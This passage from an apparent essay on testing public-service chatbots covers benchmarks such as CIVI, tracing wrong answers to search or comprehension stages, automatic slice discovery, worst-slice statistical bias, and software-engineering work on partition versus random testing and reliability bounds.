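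The Open Data Institute argues that for questions like these, "no advice is better than bad advice". But declining helps most when a model declines the questions it is likely to get wrong. Kimi K2 had the highest abstention rate, at only 1.37% of questions, and the lowest mean score. Majithia and colleagues take this combination as a sign that the model sometimes recognises the limits of its knowledge.

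The test encouraged the models to answer, because its instructions called for a concise, factual response and did not mention what to do when unsure. Adding a line that allowed the models to say they didn't know might have raised the abstention rate. Running the benchmark again with that line would show whether any extra abstentions fell on the questions with the lowest scores.

The best reply to the question about the charity's tax deadline would have been to ask what legal form the charity takes. CitizenQuery-UK scores a single reply, so a model that asked this would have been counted as abstaining or scored near zero.

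## CIVI and the choice of slices

CitizenQuery-UK has no published scores by subject. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) chose the slices for their benchmark, *CIVI*, before they wrote any questions. CIVI, released in September 2026, has 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government information. It tests search agents, language models that can search the web while working on an answer.

Every question belongs to one of four functions of government (public order and safety, economic affairs, health, and social protection), one of three countries (Canada, the United States, and Australia) and one of three levels of government (federal, state or provincial, and local). These combine into 36 cells, such as local health services in Australia. The four functions come from a United Nations classification of government spending.

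Three experts filled the cells one at a time. For each, they identified the responsible public body, collected at least 64 candidate pages from official websites and kept the 16 most useful to residents. A language model then wrote three to ten questions per page, quoting the sentences that supported each answer. Two researchers checked every question and kept 94% of them. Cells average 114 questions, ranging from 70 (federal public order and safety in Australia) to 146 (state economic affairs in the United States), because some pages produced more questions than others.

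Each question has eight options, one or more of which may be correct, and a model scores only if it selects exactly the right set. There are 255 possible selections, so guessing hardly helps, but a model that finds only two of three correct options scores zero, the same as one that finds none. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is based on a different standard, so the two figures can't be compared.

### What equal cells are for

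If a test distributed its questions in proportion to real traffic, the less popular cells would get very few. With the same number of questions in each cell, testers can measure every part of the surface with roughly the same precision, which they need in order to compare the parts.

The drawback is that the overall score doesn't describe any real service. An operator that knows what share of its traffic falls in each cell can correct this by reweighting the cell scores, but it can't recover a slice's accuracy from an average that hardly sampled that slice.

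Some tests are designed to smooth out these differences. *RADAR* (2026) gives several language models conversations about 20 government services, then averages over services and models so that the result depends less on any one of them. This is reasonable for measuring how well AI systems in general can report on a government's services, but useless for finding the service they get wrong.

CIVI's equal cells are also biased. The experts picked the most substantive pages, which may not be the ones people ask about. Every question must be answerable from a single page, so the benchmark leaves out cases where the rule is on one page and its exception is on another.

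### Results by level of government

Ten models took the test, all available by May 2026. Each could send up to three rounds of queries to the same search service and retrieve up to ten pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 78.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest, at 45.5%. Five people who answered 150 of the questions averaged 92.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.3% on the same 150. They were volunteers from the researchers' personal networks and had unlimited time, so their average shows what a careful searcher can achieve, which may be more than a typical resident would.

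| Level | Questions | Mean of ten models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 1,310 | 65.6% | 55.8% | 82.2% |
| State or provincial | 1,334 | 62.6% | 45.4% | 80.3% |
| Local | 1,453 | 56.7% | about 35% | about 73% |

(The lowest state score and both local extremes follow from the published averages and gaps.)

Scores varied less between countries, from 59.1% for Canada to 63.4% for the United States. Liu and colleagues suggest that local sources are rare in the text models learn from. This is plausible, but local questions may also just be harder. The paper doesn't break down the human scores by level, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

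The gap between models widens from 26 points on federal questions to 38 on local ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher. GPT-5.4 used search on 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and Liu and colleagues think this kept its accuracy steady. But search can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 used it on nearly every question at every level.

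Which model looks best also depends on the slice. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.4 by 5.4 points overall, but judging from the published figures, each gets about 73% of local questions right. If 80% of the questions put to a city's chatbot were local, 15% state and 5% federal, Gemini's lead would shrink to about a point and a half, and the city might reasonably choose between them on price.

Liu and colleagues publish the number of questions in each cell but not the accuracy, so the worst of the 36 cells is unknown. The averages by level could easily hide a very weak cell.

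### Tracing a wrong answer to its stage

Developers can see from a low score in a cell where to look, but not what to repair. Liu and colleagues therefore trace each wrong answer to a stage, using a procedure they call ARISE. They switch off search, give the model the page that contains the answer, and ask again. If the model still gets it wrong, they count the error as a comprehension failure.

If the model now answers correctly, the researchers check the log of the first attempt. The model either never searched (search bypass), searched but didn't find the page (retrieval failure), or found the page but still answered wrongly (grounding failure).

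On average, search bypass accounted for 34.5% of failures and retrieval failure for 37.6%. Most of the rest were grounding failures. The mix differed a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash ran a search on only 13.5% of questions, and 92.9% of its failures were bypass or retrieval failures. DeepSeek V3.2 searched almost every time, and those two types made up 48.9% of its failures. The obvious fix for Gemini 3 Flash is to make it search more often, while DeepSeek V3.2 needs a check that its answers match the pages it has found.

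GOV.UK Chat's developers, who have the logs, could use the same procedure to find out why the chatbot left Making Tax Digital out of its answer on rent.

ARISE's failure labels are imprecise. It counts a retrieval failure whenever the model didn't find the one page the question came from, even if it found another official page with the same facts. Search bypass means only that the model didn't search, and nobody knows whether a search would have found the page. Some failures are caused by the format of the test. When asked which secondary-school children still qualify for Australia's childcare subsidy, GPT-5.4 wrote out the rule correctly but ticked one wrong option. ARISE records this as a comprehension failure, though a parent reading the reply would have learned the rule.

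*EMBERS* (2026) divides the process differently and finds a different main cause of failure. It examined 384 failed runs of deep research systems, which break a question into smaller ones and search for each, and attributed each failure to the earliest error the system did not recover from. In 65.6% of cases, the system had framed the smaller questions badly. Online search accounted for 24.2% and final reasoning for 10.2%. ARISE has no category for misunderstanding the question, so a search agent that looks for the wrong thing would probably appear there as a retrieval failure. Developers who see many retrieval failures should read the search queries before they rebuild the search.

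### Ways to choose slices

CIVI's cells follow the way governments divide their work. This is useful in practice because when local social protection scores badly, the department responsible can correct its pages. But chatbots also fail for reasons unrelated to departments, such as how a question is worded.

Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, isolated the effect of wording by writing 25 questions about American benefits in two versions. One version used the agencies' language, and the other used words an applicant might use, such as "food stamps" instead of the programme's official name. A standard keyword search returned the right passage in its top five results for all 25 official versions, but for only 11 of the plain ones. The official versions shared 63% of their significant words with the right passage, and the plain versions shared 11%.

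Pairing the questions makes this small test quite powerful. Both versions express the same need and have the same right passage, so the difference can't come from one set of topics being harder. The official wording did better in all 14 pairs where the results differed, which would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. But Sapru tested only methods that depend on matching words. GOV.UK Chat searches by closeness of meaning, and may handle plain language much better.

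The quality of a chatbot's answer can depend on who is asking, even when the search works. *FormBharo* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant for rural India, cites research by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara which found that models give worse answers to users with less education or weaker English. An operator can also use pairing to test for this, by asking the same question in several languages and at several levels of fluency.

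Choosing slices by consequence means starting from a harm and working back to the questions where a wrong answer could cause it. New York's list of things a business may not do is one such slice. Missed appeal deadlines, lost benefits and emergencies would give others. A slice can be chosen this way even if it makes up a tiny share of traffic and the chatbot has never failed on it before.

Operators can also begin with the known weak points of their own system, many of which they can find mechanically. The website's editing history shows which rules changed recently. Searching the pages for "unless" and "only if" finds rules with several conditions. Comparing the subjects of phone calls with the list of pages shows which topics people ask about but the website does not cover.

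*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, built for the City of Amsterdam, that targets weak points of this kind. Its 530 Dutch prompts include questions that need recent information, contain a false assumption, leave out a necessary detail or call for narrow expertise. A model passes if it acknowledges the problem. GPT-5 had the highest score of all 31 models on general factual questions, 0.76, but scored only 0.14 on this test. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on the general questions and 0.43 on this test.

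Scores vary even more between categories than between models. GPT-4o reached 0.70 on false assumptions, while no model scored above 0.12 on narrow expertise. When every model fails a slice, testers should check the marking first, since it may give credit only for admitting ignorance on questions the model could have answered correctly.

Complaints and past incidents are the easiest source of slices, and they concern real events. But they over-represent mistakes that users can recognise, so they work better as additions to a list than as its basis.

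### A list for a city chatbot

Here is a short list for an imaginary city.

| Slice | Reason for choosing it | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Matters handled by another level of government | Subject and jurisdiction | "Where do I renew my passport?" |
| Help with bills, in everyday words | Who asks | "cant pay my water this month what happens" |
| The same questions in Spanish | Language | A translation of the question above |
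| Deadlines for appeals | Consequence | "I got an eviction order on Monday. How long do I have?" |
| Things a rule forbids | Consequence | "Can I keep the deposit to repaint the flat?" |
| Rules changed in the past 90 days | Weak point | "How much is a dog licence?" |
| Rules with several conditions | Weak point | "I'm 67 and rent out a room. Do I get the property tax discount?" |
| Subjects with no page | Weak point | "Who removes a wasps' nest from a street tree?" |
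| Past failures | Complaints | The original question and four rewordings |

The slices overlap. A question in Spanish about an eviction deadline belongs to two of them and can count towards both scores. This is much cheaper than making a separate cell for every combination. If CIVI had added five languages to its three divisions without adding questions, it would have had 180 cells with about 23 questions each, and a margin of error of about 20 points in each. (How many questions each slice should get is a separate problem, which software engineers have studied.)

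*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that researchers often drop small groups from such tests or merge them into an "other" category. It instead estimates each group's accuracy with a statistical model fitted across the groups, and reports reliable results even with fewer than 25 observations per group. *SureMap* (2024) describes an extreme form of borrowing data from other groups, which is to report the overall average for every group. When samples are small, this is often more accurate than averaging each group separately, because the separate averages are so noisy. But any method that borrows from other groups risks pulling the estimate for an unusually bad slice towards the average, and a worst-case test is meant to find such slices.

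### Letting a program find the slices

All these criteria depend on someone thinking of the right slice. Automatic slice discovery instead starts from the marked answers. A program groups the questions and reports the groups where the model does badly.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a whole benchmark as a tree. First, a language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content. A second program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then splits the questions into groups and keeps splitting those groups until each question is in its own group. Finally, the language model names every group by summarising the groups inside it.

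EvalTree then searches down from the top of the tree for groups whose accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 27 of a group's 60 questions right, which is 45%. If its true accuracy were 60%, it would do that badly only about once in 80 tries, so the group fails the test. EvalTree reports the group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups fail as well. Otherwise it continues down the tree, so that it doesn't report all of algebra when the model is weak only in abstract algebra.

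On a set of mathematics problems, EvalTree showed that GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right when counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% when using trigonometry to analyse shapes. Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods, using one part of each benchmark to find weaknesses and another to check them. Models were less accurate on the new questions in the groups EvalTree found than in those the other methods found. EvalTree was also better at recovering weaknesses the researchers had planted in artificial results. The other methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much as EvalTree in language-model use to find 20 weaknesses.

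Some of the weaknesses EvalTree found were faults in how answers were judged. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters had preferred models that complied. Someone should therefore read the answers in a weak group before anyone retrains the model.

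Automatic groups can also cut across the categories people would choose. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them, and most of its groups mix tasks from different benchmarks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared its groups of agent failures with eight fixed categories. The largest category, incomplete work, held 264 of 961 failures, which ProbeAgent spread over 163 groups. That category is too broad for a developer to know what to repair. But ProbeAgent's largest group held just 11 failures, so its groups are more useful as ideas for new tests than as measurements.

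Methods that cluster only the failures have a further problem, because their groups leave out similar questions the model got right. Suppose four failed questions all concern pensions. The group might be described as "questions about pensions", even though the model may have answered 90 other pension questions correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models doing badly on a discovered slice often don't do badly on the complete slice it seems to represent. EvalTree mostly avoids this problem by building its tree from the questions alone and adding the scores afterwards.

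People can help by checking groups as they form. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which errors to show an annotator, who confirmed whether they belonged together. In detecting toxic comments, the program approached full accuracy on several slices with 2% to 10% of the labels. But a program that groups existing test questions can't find a weakness in a subject those questions don't cover.

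### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

With 114 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the margin of error for one CIVI cell is about 9 points. Someone who looks at 36 cells and picks the lowest is likely to pick one that was unlucky. If every cell has true accuracy a and n questions, the expected lowest score is roughly

a − c × √(a(1 − a)/n)

where c grows with the number of cells. It is about 1.2 for five cells, 2.1 for 36 and 2.5 for 100. Here is what happens when every slice is truly at 60%:

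| Number of slices | Expected lowest score, 114 questions each | Expected lowest score, 30 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 41% |
| 100 | 48% | 38% |

The highest of 36 cells would be about 70%, so a report could show a 20-point gap between the best and worst cells of a model that does equally well in all of them.

In CIVI the problem is probably larger, because each cell's questions come from only 16 pages. If the search can't find a page, the model may get all seven or so questions about it wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per page and ρ is the correlation between results for the same page. If ρ is 0.2, which is a guess, 114 questions give about as much information as 51 independent ones. The margin of error then grows to 13 points, and the expected lowest score falls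 to the mid-40s.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that this affects every common measure of the differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst. All six measures they examined came out too high in their simulations. They recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce. Suppose the scores of CIVI's 36 cells had a standard deviation of 7 points. Chance alone would give 4.6, so the true standard deviation would be √(7² − 4.6²) ≈ 5.3 points. Testers can use this method to check whether the cells really differ, but not to identify which ones are bad.

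Testers could also require stronger evidence before flagging a cell. Flagging only cells that score below roughly 46% would keep the risk of any false alarm among 36 cells at about 5%. But testers would then miss a cell whose true accuracy was 50% about four times in five. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, and leaves users to do so when they set the threshold.

The better remedy is to use the first test to find slices that may be weak, then test those slices on new questions. The new score is not biased downward, because nobody chose the slice based on those answers. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) applied this check to slice discovery tools, measuring accuracy on a new sample for every weakness that users thought they had found. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) split their data in a similar way to study the opposite error, the inflated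 scores of top-ranked models. They ranked the models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points.

Testers should retest several of the lowest-scoring cells, not just the lowest. If one cell were truly at 50% and the other 35 at 60%, the weaker cell would score lowest only about half the time, but it would be among the lowest five about five times in six. About 190 new, independent questions per retested cell would give an 80% chance of showing that a cell truly at 50% is below 60%. These questions should come from new pages, because any bad luck in the choice of the original 16 would affect further questions about them too. CIVI's experts started with at least four times as many pages as they kept, so unused pages should be available.

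If someone chose the slices in advance because wrong answers there could do harm, and testers report all of them, the scores don't need this correction. A poor score on eviction deadlines is then an unbiased estimate, because nobody picked the slice for its low score.

The same trap can make a useless repair look like a success. Suppose the lowest-scoring cell scores 50% although its true accuracy is 60%. The developers rewrite some instructions, which doesn't affect accuracy, and test the cell again on new questions. It will probably score about 60%, and they will believe they gained ten points. To find out whether the repair worked, they have to test the old version on the new questions too.

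## Random and partitioned testing in software engineering

Once testers have a list of slices, they must decide how many questions to put in each, or whether to ignore the slices and draw every question at random from real use. Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about this choice between partition testing, which divides the inputs into slices and tests each one, and random testing, which draws from all inputs at once.

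Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the argument to two books. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final check of a program. A year later, Myers called it "probably the poorest" method of designing tests. Partition testing had the better reputation because it uses what testers know about a program and makes them try every feature.

### The chance of catching a failure

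Let θ be the share of real questions that a chatbot answers badly. As in the bound for AVA, n independent random questions all get good answers with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one failure is

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

In partition testing, the tester puts n₁ questions in slice 1, n₂ in slice 2 and so on, with n in total. If slice i fails at rate θᵢ, the probability becomes

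P(partition) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

The overall failure rate is the average of the slice rates weighted by traffic share, θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ.

If all the inputs in a slice succeeded or failed together, one test would be enough for the whole slice. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* notes that sampling from such slices would be the most effective technique, but that realistic methods only approximate them. The debate was about how much partition testing gains when some inputs in a slice succeed and others fail.

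### What the simulations found

Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared random and partition testing on simulated programs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) describe the set-up in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Each program's inputs were divided into 25 or 50 slices, with randomly chosen shares of use. Each slice had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9% of them. The simulated tester ran either one test per slice or the same number of tests at random.

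Partition testing was only slightly more effective than random testing. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 slices, so random testing was the better choice when running seven more tests took less effort than defining the slices.

Hamlet and Taylor thought it counterintuitive that the best systematic method should barely beat the worst, so they varied the number of slices, the tests per slice and the failure rates. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as systematic testing. They then questioned the model itself, because its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should, and its slices were unrelated to where failures were likely.

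Partition testing's advantage over random testing grew when the failure-prone slices were used less often. With no link between failure rate and frequency of use, partition testing found a failure 68% of the time and random testing 58%. With a strong link, the figures were 71% and 48%. In another model, random tests seldom reached most of the slices. Partition testing was clearly better if at least 1% of those slices failed on every input, but random testing was significantly better if only 0.1% did. Making the slices less uniform reduced partition testing's effectiveness by at most 22%.

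Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains only by testing more heavily where failures can occur. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code with a history of failure, code written by the least experienced programmer, and code that its own designer feels uneasy about.

These results depend on invented failure rates, and Hamlet and Taylor acknowledged that their theory needed empirical studies. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defended partition testing and argued that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect.

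### An allocation that is never worse than random

As Chen and colleagues explain, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed analytically in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing does well when some slice contains a high density of failures, and can do far worse than random testing when the slices with failures get too few tests. They also showed that partition testing can never do worse than random testing when all slices are the same size and get the same number of tests.

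Real slices are rarely the same size. Chen and Yu (1994) extended the guarantee to slices of any size, provided each one gets tests in proportion to its size. For a chatbot, traffic share can serve as the size, so slice i gets nᵢ = wᵢn questions. The proof rests on the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean:

(1 − θ₁)^w₁ × … × (1 − θₖ)^wₖ ≤ w₁(1 − θ₁) + … + wₖ(1 − θₖ) = 1 − θ

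Raising both sides to the power n turns the left side into the chance that a proportional test misses every failure, and the right side into the chance that a random test does. The two chances are equal only if all slices fail at the same rate.

In 2000, Chen and Yu proved that no other allocation has this guarantee, because any other gives some slice less than its share of the tests, and all the failures might be in that slice.

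The guarantee is worth having, but the gain is usually small. Suppose a program's inputs are divided into 1,000 equally used slices, and the program always fails on one of them. One test per slice is certain to find the failure, while 1,000 random tests find it 63% of the time. In Hamlet and Taylor's simplest model, with equally used slices and one test in each, this is the largest advantage partition testing can have. In an experiment reported by Chen and colleagues on published programs with planted errors, one test in each of many equal slices beat random testing by about 7.5% on average, and by 27% at best.

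Exact proportions are often impossible. With 200 questions, a slice with 0.1% of traffic would get a fifth of a question. Chen and Yu solve this by giving every slice one question, then giving each further question to the slice with the fewest questions relative to its size. Testers can stop at any point and still have a sensible allocation.

### Picking the right slice and the wrong one

Suppose 2% of the questions a chatbot receives are sensitive, and it fails on 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.298%. The testers have 200 questions.

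| Allocation of 200 questions | Chance of catching at least one failure |
|---|---|
| All at random | 45% |
| 4 in the sensitive slice, 196 elsewhere (proportional) | 46% |
| 100 in the sensitive slice, 100 elsewhere | Over 99.9% |
| 100 in an equally small slice that never fails, 100 elsewhere | 26% |

Proportional sampling helps here about as much as asking seven more random questions. Putting half the questions in the sensitive slice makes finding a failure almost certain. In the last row, the testers have picked the wrong slice. If the overall failure rate is still 0.298%, the other 98% of traffic must fail at a rate of 0.304%, and only 100 questions test that traffic.

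Slicing therefore helps only when the slices match where the failures are, but the testers don't need to be very sure of their choice. If they are right, their chance of catching a failure rises from 45% to nearly 100%, and if they are wrong, it falls to 26%. In this example, slicing improves their overall chances as long as they are right more than about a quarter of the time.

Random testing looks even weaker for learning about the sensitive slice. *STADS* (2018), which compares finding bugs to discovering species, gives a formula from Duran and Ntafos for the expected number of errors that a random test discovers. By the same reasoning, n random questions expose a failure in slice i with probability 1 − (1 − wᵢθᵢ)ⁿ. With 200 questions, this probability is 33% for the sensitive slice. In the other 67% of cases, any failures the test finds come from other slices.

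### Three aims and three allocations

Testers may want to estimate average performance, find failures to repair, or show that the system doesn't perform badly on any group of inputs. Each aim calls for a different allocation of tests across the groups.

For estimating the average, statisticians use Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman. It gives each slice a number of questions proportional to

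wᵢ × √(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ))

Larger slices get more questions because they count for more in the average. Slices with failure rates closer to 50% also get more, because their results vary more from sample to sample. In the example, the sensitive slice gets 32 of the 200 questions, eight times its proportional share.

The table compares the allocations. Its last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated overall failure rate and the true one.

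| Allocation | Sensitive slice | Elsewhere | Expected number of failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 4 | About 196 | 0.6 | 0.39 points |
| Proportional | 4 | 196 | 0.6 | 0.37 points |
| Neyman | 32 | 168 | 3.4 | 0.26 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 10.1 | 0.32 points |
| Sensitive slice only | 200 | 0 | 20 | No estimate possible |

With Neyman allocation, 200 questions estimate the average as precisely as about 435 questions chosen at random. But the allocation depends on each slice's failure rate, which testers have to estimate from a small pilot test. If the pilot finds no failures in a slice, the formula gives that slice no questions, so testers should set a minimum number per slice.

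The equal allocation produces about ten failures in 200 questions, which would give an estimated failure rate of 5% if the results were not reweighted by traffic share. The chatbot actually fails on 0.3% of traffic.

Developers looking for failures to repair should put most of their questions in the slices where they expect the chatbot to fail. Ten bad answers from one slice may reveal a pattern that a single bad answer may not. Once developers understand the pattern, they learn little from further questions in that slice and should move to the next suspicious one.

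A test designed to find failures is a poor measure of average behavior once those failures are fixed. Hamlet and Taylor warn that a release test assembled from debugging tests is particularly untrustworthy, because the small, failure-prone groups of inputs that are good for debugging do not represent normal use.

The third aim, showing that no slice is bad, calls for roughly equal numbers of questions in each slice, regardless of traffic, as in CIVI's cells. If every answer in the example had been good, the zero-failure bound on the sensitive slice's failure rate would be 53% with four questions, 8.9% with 32, and 3.0% with 100.

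Testing every slice can give testers too much confidence in a program. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing one test in each of 100 slices gives high confidence only that the overall failure rate is below about 1 in 25. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 4.6 million random tests without a failure, and choosing slices cleverly can't make up for running far fewer.

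### Bounding twenty slices at once

Suppose an operator wants to show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 20 slices. For a single slice, 299 random questions with no failures are enough at 95% confidence. But if the failure rate were slightly above 1% in all 20 slices, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed this test.

To keep the risk of wrongly clearing any slice to 5%, testers can divide it among the slices, which leaves 0.25% for each. They then need n clean questions per slice, where

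0.99ⁿ = 0.0025

This gives n ≈ 597, or about 12,000 questions in all. At ten minutes per answer, marking them would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

An operator who will release the chatbot only if all 20 slices pass without a failure needs only 299 questions per slice, or 5,980 in all. The operator would release a chatbot with a bad slice only if that slice passed its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening regardless of the number of other slices. But one failure in any slice blocks the release. With 597 questions per slice, testers can still separately clear the slices that had no failures.

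Both rules are hard to pass, even for a good chatbot. If it failed on only 0.1% of questions in every slice, it would answer all 5,980 without a failure about once in 400 tries. With 597 questions per slice, about 11 of the 20 slices would have no failures. Testers can decide in advance to tolerate one failure per slice, but then they need about 820 questions in each.

Operators need even fewer test questions if they allow higher failure rates in slices where failures do less harm. A 5% limit takes only 117 questions without a failure per slice at the same joint confidence. If four dangerous slices must be below 1% and the other 16 below 5%, the total falls from about 12,000 questions to about 4,300.

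### The limit for very small failure rates

Asking twelve thousand questions is a lot of work, but an organisation could do it. Two papers from 1993 examined software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where the acceptable failure rates are so low that testing can't confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

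The same arithmetic applies to chatbots at more modest levels of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails less than once in 100,000 questions, testers need about 300,000 random tests with no failures. Marking them by hand would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the limit as a forecast. Someone with no prior knowledge of a program watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it will run without failure for a further time t is

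t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count questions instead of hours, then after 1,000 clean answers there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, and about a 0.1% chance that the next million will be.

Software improves as engineers fix bugs, so one could try to measure the trend and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to under 0.1% per input as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

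Testing finds frequent bugs before rare ones, so each improvement takes longer than the one before. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

Another approach is to combine several imperfect safeguards. If one in 1,000 of a chatbot's drafts is bad and a checker misses one bad draft in 100, users should see one bad answer in 100,000. But this holds only if the checker's misses are unrelated to what made the draft bad. If the model and the checker both overlook the same condition, the checker might miss half the bad drafts, and users would see one bad answer in 2,000.

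Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test the assumption that the versions fail independently. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. GOV.UK Chat uses the same language model to write and check its answers, so testers should measure the failure rate of the whole system instead of multiplying the rates of its parts.

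People can also use other evidence, such as the record of similar products or a mathematical proof about part of the design. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but not enough to justify very high confidence after a short test, because an observer would have to be almost convinced before the test began.

A revised system needs new evidence, as AVA does after each change of model. A repair might improve the program or introduce a worse fault, and the earlier clean tests can't rule out a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it.

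These limits still apply in engineering practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such reliability. In 1993, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let engineers assume a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety software, which led them to add separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a city could answer questions about eviction deadlines with a fixed text that a lawyer has approved. It would then have to test whether the chatbot recognises those questions.

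### From programs to chatbots

The formulas for catching a failure apply to chatbots with little change. Because a chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next, θ becomes the chance that a random question, asked once, gets a bad answer. The guarantee for proportional sampling also holds, as long as testers draw questions independently within each slice and use the correct traffic shares.

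Partitioned testing's assumption that one test can represent a slice of inputs does not hold for chatbots. Even if a slice contains only one question, worded one way, a chatbot can give both good and bad answers to it, as New York's did on housing vouchers.

The size of a slice also means something different for chatbots. Chen and colleagues measure size by counting inputs and treat them all as equally likely, partly because testers often don't know how people will use a program and partly because faults in rarely used areas matter too. Counting a chatbot's possible inputs would be pointless because most are nonsense, so testers have to use traffic shares, which they can only guess before launch. They also have to sample rare but dangerous slices more heavily than their traffic would suggest, which loses the guarantee.

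The traffic a chatbot receives also changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A reliability bound from a pilot with small businesses would therefore not hold for pensioners, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

Wording and context greatly increase the number of slices. If testers divide 20 subjects by five styles of wording and three kinds of preceding conversation, they have 300 slices. To show with 95% joint confidence that the failure rate in every slice is below 1%, they need about 866 questions per slice with no failures, or 260,000 in all. The number needed per slice grows slowly as slices are added, but the total is more than most organisations can manage. They have to choose the few combinations that matter most and accept weaker evidence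 about the rest.

Running the questions would be easier than judging the answers. Butler and Finelli found that testers can measure very high reliability in systems that receive inputs slowly in real use but run quickly in a test. Chatbots can answer many test questions at once, and at the price the Alaska team paid for one configuration, 300,000 queries would cost about $1,650. But Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it, as the Alaska team found.

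A model judge would be faster, but a clean result would then cover only the failures it can detect. If the judge catches half of all bad answers, testers need twice as many clean tests for the same bound. If it wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, 300,000 tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to review.

Engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output. They run related inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent. For instance, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for 10° and 370°. A tester could tell GOV.UK Chat about a pensioner with £36,000 of taxable income, then about one with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 in wages. If the chatbot says only one of them has to repay the winter fuel payment, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the rule.

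*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) brought proportional sampling to this kind of testing, which other researchers have already applied to language models. The paper proves that proportional sampling is never worse than random selection, however the tester divides the inputs. On eight programs with 184 planted faults, proportional sampling generally beat existing selection methods. None of the programs was a chatbot, but the proof concerns how testers select inputs, so it should apply to chatbots wherever testers can define slices of the inputs and draw from them fairly.

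Each test becomes a group of related questions, so a budget of 200 questions allows only 100 pairs. Zhou and colleagues also note that failing groups are distributed differently from failing single inputs. A slice with many wrong answers may contain few contradictions. For example, the ten wrong answers about housing vouchers in New York matched, so they would have passed a consistency check.

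## Forecasting failures from small tests

Testers who record only whether each answer was good or bad need about 300,000 random questions without a failure to show that a chatbot fails less than once in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the Canadian institute Mila and the University of California, Berkeley, try to learn more from each question by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. From the questions that come closest, they predict how close the worst questions will come in a deployment up to hundreds of times larger than the test.

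### A question that passed once

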